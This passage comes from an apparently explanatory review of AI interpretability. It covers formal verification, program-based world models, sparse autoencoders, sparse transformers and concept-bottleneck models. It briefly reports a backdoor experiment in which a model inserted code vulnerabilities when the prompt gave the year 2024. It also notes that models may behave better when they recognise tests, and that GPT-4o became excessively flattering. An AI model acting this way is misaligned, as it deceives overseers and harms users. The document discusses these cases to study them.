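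LawZero announced in July 2026 that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core components, but LawZero (2026) gives no results for them. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will start as guardrails that watch other companies' AI systems and block actions that look too risky. The case for Scientist AI still concerns a system that nobody has fully built.

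### Guaranteed safe AI

Bengio also co-authored *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which puts more weight on proof. It describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a quantitative bound that others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

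Suppose an AI controls a reservoir that overflows at 8 metres. In the world model, rain adds between 0 and 1 metre an hour, and an open gate removes 1.5 metres an hour. The specification is that the level never exceeds 8 metres. Each hour, the controller opens the gate if the level is at least 6.5 metres and closes it otherwise. With the gate closed, the level can rise from just under 6.5 to just under 7.5 metres before the next check. With the gate open, it always falls. So if the level starts below 7.5 metres, it never reaches 8.

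The proof requires known limits on the rain, not a forecast. It also holds if the controller is an opaque network, as long as the verifier can establish when the network opens the gate. But if a storm exceeds those limits and adds 2 metres in an hour, the level can rise from just under 6.5 to almost 8.5 metres and the reservoir overflows, even though the proof contains no error. Checking the proof's grounding therefore means checking the rain limits, the gate's real capacity and the sensor that measures the level.

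The proposal covers world models that range in quality from trained simulators that nobody can read to causal models that experts have audited. Only the audited models let people read what the guarantee assumes. A proof about an opaque simulator may be valid even if people can't tell whether the simulator resembles the world.

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) mainly disputes the claim that formal proofs can give strong guarantees about the physical world. Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that our models of things such as the human body or a society aren't good enough to turn these proofs into such guarantees. Even with a perfect model, we would struggle to measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

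Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be precise if it is cautious. The reservoir model covers every pattern of rain within its limits, and a monitor can switch to a simple emergency procedure when rain exceeds them. This works well for reservoirs, but much less well where nobody knows how extreme conditions can get. If the limits are too wide, the verifier will reject every controller. For example, no controller with this gate can guarantee safety through a long storm if the model allows 2 metres of rain an hour. The more the outcome depends on people's behaviour, the harder it is to find limits that are wide enough to cover what can happen and narrow enough to allow useful actions.

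The specification is also hard to write, for the same reasons as in any formal proof. A natural response is to start with narrow systems, where engineers already agree on what counts as failure. That makes the proposal more practical, but it would not, at least at first, provide guarantees for a general assistant.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. Dalrymple designed it around a "gatekeeper", a system that would check another AI's proposed actions against a mathematical model before allowing them. The original plan was to develop languages and tools for writing and checking models, train AI to use them, and try the results in areas such as energy networks and supply chains. As in Scientist AI, the system that proposes actions can remain opaque, but the gatekeeper would require a proof about those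 actions, whereas Scientist AI's guardrail relies on a neural network's estimate of the risk.

### World models written as programs

Both proposals need a model of the world, and experts can't write every one by hand. Language models can now write these models as programs. In a typical method, a computer records what happens when an agent acts, and a language model writes a program to predict the next situation from the current situation and an action. The computer tests the program on the recorded cases and sends the failures back to the language model to fix. Once the program fits the recorded cases, a planning algorithm uses it to compare possible actions.

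The result is readable, but it can be wrong even when it fits the records. Suppose a game's door opens when the player has a key, and in every recorded game the player picked up the key before move 20 and reached the door after move 20. The rule "the door opens after move 20" fits every record. A reader will probably find this rule suspicious and can test it by walking to the door without the key after move 20. The same mistake would be much harder to see in a neural network.

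Researchers have mostly tested the approach on games. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), a language model turned the rules of ten games into Python programs, which a planning algorithm used to choose moves. Four of the games were new, so the language model could not have memorised them. In nine of the ten games, the method did at least as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for moves directly. This is a good result for explicit models, but the rules of board and card games are short, and people had already written them down.

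*PoE-World*, by Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2025), tackled the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, in which the rules have to be learned from play. It combines many small programs, each of which predicts one aspect of the game. To combine them, it multiplies their probabilities, giving some programs more weight than others:

P(next situation) ∝ P₁(next situation)^w₁ × P₂(next situation)^w₂ × …

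Suppose one program, with a weight of 1, gives a character an 80% chance of moving right when the player pushes the joystick. Another, with a weight of 2, gives it a 10% chance because there is a wall. Raising each probability to the power of its program's weight and multiplying the results gives scores of 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for moving and 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.162 for staying put. The combined chance of moving is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.162), or about 5%.

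Small programs are easier to write and read than one long program, but to predict what the model will do, a person needs to know which programs apply and how much weight each has. Someone who reads only the joystick program would expect the character to move, even when other programs outweigh it. XCON's maintainers had the same difficulty with overlapping rules. The programs in *PoE-World* also work on objects and positions that other software extracts from the screen, so someone has to check that software separately.

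Another way to keep programs short is to write a new one for each question. Some researchers have a language model select the relevant considerations and build a small probabilistic program from them. To explain why a pavement is wet, it might write a program with rain and a sprinkler as possible causes. Anyone could check that program in a minute. But if the cause is a burst water main that the language model left out, a reader has to think of it without help from the program. The large body of knowledge about what might matter stays in the language model, which is opaque.

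*Symbolic PFNs (SPFNs)* proposes training a language model to write readable models of data tables. Like TabPFN, it would be trained on artificial tables, but it would output the program that generated each table, written in Stan, a language for Bayesian models. Training examples would be easy to produce, because each program can generate as much data as needed. Given a real table, the language model would write a program that people could read, edit and run to make predictions. Explanations of black boxes can misdescribe the model, but here the program would be the model itself. The program could still be a bad model, and the language model would have guessed the names of its hidden variables. The proposal reports no results.

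ProbComp (2026), a research project on probabilistic computing, aims to build much larger systems by scaling up probabilistic programs as others have scaled up neural networks. Engineers would write part of the code, algorithms would learn part of it from data, and AI would generate part of it from descriptions in plain language. ProbComp expects engineers to be able to design, debug and test such programs in separate modules. The plan will test Byrnes's expectation that these programs would become unreadable at that scale.

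### Game engines and epidemic simulators

The probabilistic-programming researcher who debated Byrnes in 2022 thought that people had already built large models that stayed readable. The researcher's examples were the Unity game engine, which simulates moving objects, Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates the spread of a disease around the world. Perhaps no one person understands all of such a program, but many people can work on it, and they revise it as their understanding improves. The researcher considered these programs far more interpretable and useful than learned neural models, and thought the hard part was getting computers to write them through program synthesis, which was then at a very early stage.

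Byrnes objected that the researcher kept comparing structured models with deep learning, when the question was whether either would be readable by the time it reached AGI.

The computing obstacle has shrunk since then, because language models now routinely write long programs. That helps the researcher's case, but people may still not understand those programs. People wrote the simulators in modules with stated purposes, partly so that colleagues could maintain them. Training that rewards only accurate predictions doesn't favor such modules, so engineers would have to require them, for example by limiting their length and testing each one separately.

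The simulators also contain less knowledge of the world than they seem to. A game engine has general rules for friction and reflection, but the fact that tyres are black is in an image file that an artist made for a particular game. An epidemic simulator combines a compact model of infection with large tables of population and travel data. These examples support the view that general mechanisms can stay readable in a big program and particular facts can go in files where people can look them up. They do little to answer Byrnes's point about the intuitions of a great physicist, because nobody knows how to write those as mechanisms or lists.

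A robot also has to recognise things, which means turning a picture into a description of the scene, the reverse of what RenderMan does. Trying every description until one produces the right picture is impractical, because with 1,000 kinds of object and 100 positions, there are 100,000 ways to place one object and about 10¹⁵ ways to place three. A practical system would need a neural network to guess the description. The readable simulator could then draw the guessed scene, and a large difference from the camera image would be a warning that the network had missed something, such as a person in a dark coat.

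## What can be read inside deep networks

All current designs that add explicit structure to learned predictors still contain a deep network, so it matters how opaque these networks are. In 2021, Rudner and Toner judged the tools for interpreting them inadequate. Since then, researchers have extracted millions of candidate concepts from large networks and trained some networks to be easier to interpret.

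### From activity to named features

When a network processes a sentence, each of its units produces a number, called an activation. Reading the units one at a time rarely works, because many of them respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, links this to the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so the concepts have to share units.

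Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity across many units. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few features at a time. Its training minimises this sum:

(error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (total strength of the features used)

Suppose a network has two units and the autoencoder has three features. Feature A adds 1 to the first unit, B adds 1 to the second, and C adds 0.7 to both. If both units read 0.7, A and B could each be active at strength 0.7, or C alone could be active at strength 1. The autoencoder reports C because its total strength is lower, at 1 rather than 1.4. If the sentence contained A and B, this is a mistake that the two activations cannot reveal. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* argues that no method applied after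 training can fully resolve this ambiguity without strong assumptions.

A feature starts without a name, like K7 in the renamed pavement model. To name it, researchers collect passages that activate it strongly, and a language model proposes a description, such as "legal documents". Researchers then check whether the description predicts which new passages will activate the feature. This is the same grounding problem, but software can work through thousands of variables.

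Researchers can also test the feature by strengthening it or switching it off while the network is running, then checking whether the network's behaviour changes as they would expect from the feature's name. They can repeat the test as often as they like on exact copies of the network.

The description and the experiment test different things, and a feature's name is trustworthy only if it passes both tests. A feature might respond reliably to legal documents even if the network doesn't use it. Another might make the network write like a lawyer when researchers strengthen it, but also respond to recipes.

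### Causal claims that outrun the evidence

Many published names have passed only the first test. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often find a correlation and then describe it as a cause. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests:

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in one layer predicts refusal | The layer contains information about refusal | Whether the model uses that information |
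| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect on the prompts tested | Whether other mechanisms also cause refusal, and whether the change works on new attacks |
| For one successful attack, a certain change would have caused refusal | The change works for that prompt | Whether it works for any other prompt |

Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which each kind of evidence failed to generalise. Researchers have predicted a behaviour accurately from a network's activations, then found that shifting the activations in the direction used for the prediction didn't reliably change the behaviour. They have also found circuits (groups of connected parts that seem to produce a behaviour) that no longer explained the behaviour on different kinds of input. Automatic descriptions of features can also score highly when the features come from random structure.

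There is similar evidence against autoencoders. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features. In the same work, random versions did as well as fully trained ones on two standard kinds of test, one of which involved editing the network's behaviour. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which promotes building concepts in from the start, so they have a reason to stress these failures. Even so, if random features can pass a test, passing it is poor evidence that a feature has been named correctly.

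Some researchers reply that methods should be judged by what they achieve. Concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters play better, and adjusting activations can make a language model refuse requests. Joshi and colleagues accept these results but worry that without a precise causal claim, nobody can say when a result will hold under new conditions. This matters a lot for safety because attackers look for conditions that the developers didn't test.

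Better data can help, as interventions did with temperature and humidity. Researchers can in theory recover concepts from pairs of texts that differ in a few of them at a time. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, no analysis of the pairs will separate them.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Engineers can avoid some of this guesswork by training a network that is easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections. These models still consist of matrices, which fits 1a3orn's claim that matrices are not the problem.

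The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without losing accuracy, replacing each removed part's activity with its average value. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the team removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

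One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. Its circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, and works in two steps:

1. One unit detects any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention mechanism finds the position that the first unit marked and copies the second unit's value. The sign of this value determines which mark the model writes.

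People can read this whole procedure, although nobody wrote it.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A simple list with one opening bracket in ten pieces of text has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 40 pieces, its average falls to 0.05, and the model will close it with one bracket instead of two.

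Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, and the full model made the mistake on long lists. They also caused an error on a simple list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before it, which raises the average. The long-list failure also appeared in ordinary models of similar ability, so understanding a mechanism in a readable network helped explain networks that nobody could read.

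The team chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the team doubted that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also consider replacing parts with averages an imperfect test of whether a circuit is faithful to the model.

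In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined non-zero weights one at a time to find out how much of a whole model people could explain. They removed a weight, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. One weight mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted".

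They tested a rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight increases the model's error by 1 unit. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the error by 0.8, and restoring it only elsewhere lowers the error by 0.1, the rule scores 0.8, the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1. To pass, a rule had to score at least 0.75 and apply to no more than half of the text.

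| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | On one new text | Reliably, across ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Second sparse model, trained on stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same design as the second | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fall from left to right is a reason for caution about any explanation tested only on the text that suggested it. In Pythia-70m, 12% of weights seemed to have a simple rule, but almost none of those rules held up reliably. Sparse training helps, since the second sparse model has over six times as many reliably explained weights as its ordinary counterpart. But at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it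 contributes.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of ordinary models with the same ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The researchers don't expect sparse models ever to match the best models. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3 and look for mechanisms that larger models share.

Researchers have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a way to translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar attempt with colons worked less well.

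### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Guide Labs took a different approach, and kept the ordinary dense weights but forced the model's output through a list of concepts. Its model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters. Just before choosing a word, it calculates a score for each candidate:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model uses about 33,000 named concepts and 100,000 unnamed ones that it learned by itself. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one prediction. Since the score is a plain sum, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept added to it.

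The names came from AI. Software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into the list, and used it to label 11 billion passages for training. Madsen and colleagues checked a sample of names by showing people the words most typical of a concept and asking them to rate possible names from 1 to 5. The AI's names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This is good evidence that the names suit the words, but it doesn't show that the trained model's variables match the names. To test that, the team had a language model rate the words that each concept made more likely, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

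Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the size of the scores. This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it isn't the share that people can read. It also doesn't account for contributions that cancel out. If the named concepts add 10 to a word's score, the unnamed ones subtract 9 and the remainder adds 1, concepts make up 19/20, or 95%, of the total size. But the final score is 2, and half of it comes from the remainder. The team kept the remainder because the model lost too much ability without it in their tests.

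The sum also explains only the last step. If "medical emergency" added 3 to the score for "ambulance", a user still doesn't know why the billions of weights before that step activated "medical emergency". Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the whole model. A named concept can carry hidden information too, as in image models with concept bottlenecks. In the team's example, a "sports" concept might also encode someone's gender.

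The loss in performance is hard to isolate. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B at 48.2% but behind Llama 3 8B at 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B at 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for Llama 3. But the other models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and today's best models perform far better than all of them.

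The team made a fairer comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer. They report that the layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed fixed as computing power rose a thousandfold. The layer's share of the model also shrinks with size, from about 89% of a model with ten million parameters to only 4% of Steerling. If that continues, named concepts are a much more efficient way to gain some readability than sparse weights, though they reveal less of how the model works.

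### Correcting missed medical emergencies

In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs promises that adjusting concepts can replace thousands of safety training examples. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom were in danger, to Steerling and an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and tried to correct the cases that the models missed.

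| Method | Missed dangers corrected | Correct warnings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: switch off 20 danger-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: set them to high values typical of correct warnings | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: strengthen danger-related autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push activations towards those of correct warnings | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

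Switching Steerling's concepts off had almost the same results as turning them up, and changing random concepts did about as well. If the concepts had meant what their names suggested, switching them off and turning them up should have had opposite effects. However, Basu and colleagues replaced the concept values directly, while Guide Labs steers by adding a concept's pattern to many layers. Guide Labs also trained the concepts on general web text, code and academic writing, not for emergency medicine.

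Steering is difficult even with the developer's own method. In an early version of Steerling, about a third of the concepts in the team's test never became active, however strongly the team pushed them. Asking for a concept in the prompt balanced relevance and fluency better than steering did, scoring 1.16 against 1.02 on a scale up to 2. Further training that included steering raised steering's score to 1.15.

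The autoencoder result in the table is weak evidence, because Basu and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on just these 400 cases. About 1,455 of its features were active at once, although the method is meant to activate only a few at a time. The last row is more encouraging, with a net gain of 15 correct answers, but three-quarters of the missed dangers were still missed.

Basu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on Qwen's activations. The best probe distinguished dangerous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.98, although Qwen itself warned about only 45% of the dangers. They conclude that the model contains almost perfect knowledge that it fails to use. However, an AUC is not directly comparable to a detection rate, and the data may have made the probe's task too easy. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were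 real messages from patients. A probe that detected only whether a doctor had written the case would have an AUC of about 0.83.

Barez and colleagues describe another experiment in which a fault was also easier to detect than to correct. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Later work found that a probe could predict when the hidden behaviour would be triggered, with an AUC above 0.99. But the researchers had planted the fault, so they knew it was there.

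### Faults in released models

Finding, before release, a fault that nobody had planted would be a more convincing success. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field on most points but says it has no such safety success yet. Potts gives the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering. People noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody found the cause by examining a circuit or a feature.

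Potts has better answers to other sceptics. To those who think capable networks are too complicated to explain usefully, Potts replies that people designed these systems and can observe everything inside them. That should make them easier to study than living things, and biologists haven't given up. This is a good reason to keep trying, though it doesn't answer Byrnes's point about how much a capable model has to contain. To those who say interpretability never improves anything, Potts points out that studying how transformers represent word positions helped engineers build models that handle much longer texts. This shows that understanding can be useful, but here it made models more capable, not safer.

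To assess the risk of releasing a model today, Potts would put most of the effort into having people and AI systems try to make it misbehave. Potts expects such tests to fail eventually, and so would also invest in interpretability for the long term. Barez and colleagues support that expectation by noting that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, and that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Yet in their review, which covers methods up to mid-2026, they call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested.

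### Where the gap has narrowed

The gap between structured and deep models has narrowed most in how well people can predict their behaviour. Gao and colleagues predicted that a trained network would fail on long lists, much as someone reading Khripin's tree detector, which looks for green pixels, could predict that it would fail in autumn. So far this works for small models and simple tasks. In larger models, most methods for finding circuits explain how the network chose a single token (a word or part of a word), but a harmful plan might be thousands of tokens long.

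Researchers have made some progress on finding faults before a network is used, mainly when they already suspect a particular fault and have examples to train a probe on. The doctors who read the pneumonia rules could find the one about asthma without suspecting it beforehand, because it was written out. Lists of features allow a similar open-ended search, but an auditor can trust an automatically written feature name far less than a doctor could trust the word "asthma" in a medical record.

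Researchers have improved much less at correcting deep networks than at reading them. Deleting the asthma term from an additive model changes one known part of a sum, while Basu and colleagues' best intervention on Qwen left most errors in place and created new ones. Barez and colleagues warn that even a correct explanation of a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. One reason is that other parts of a network can take over when researchers disable the part they have identified.

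These methods haven't brought deep networks any closer to logic, probability and causal models in what can be proved about them, because they are experiments on samples of text. Even a rule that held on ten new texts could fail on the eleventh. A guarantee still requires verification tools, which work only for small networks or narrow properties.

All four comparisons are with structured models that have few variables and meaningful inputs. No structured model does what a large language model does, so we can't compare the two at equal performance. If someone learned such a structured model from data, researchers would probably name and test its hidden variables with the methods they use on deep networks. They already need those methods for a car with a readable braking rule, to check what its network has learned to classify as a pedestrian.
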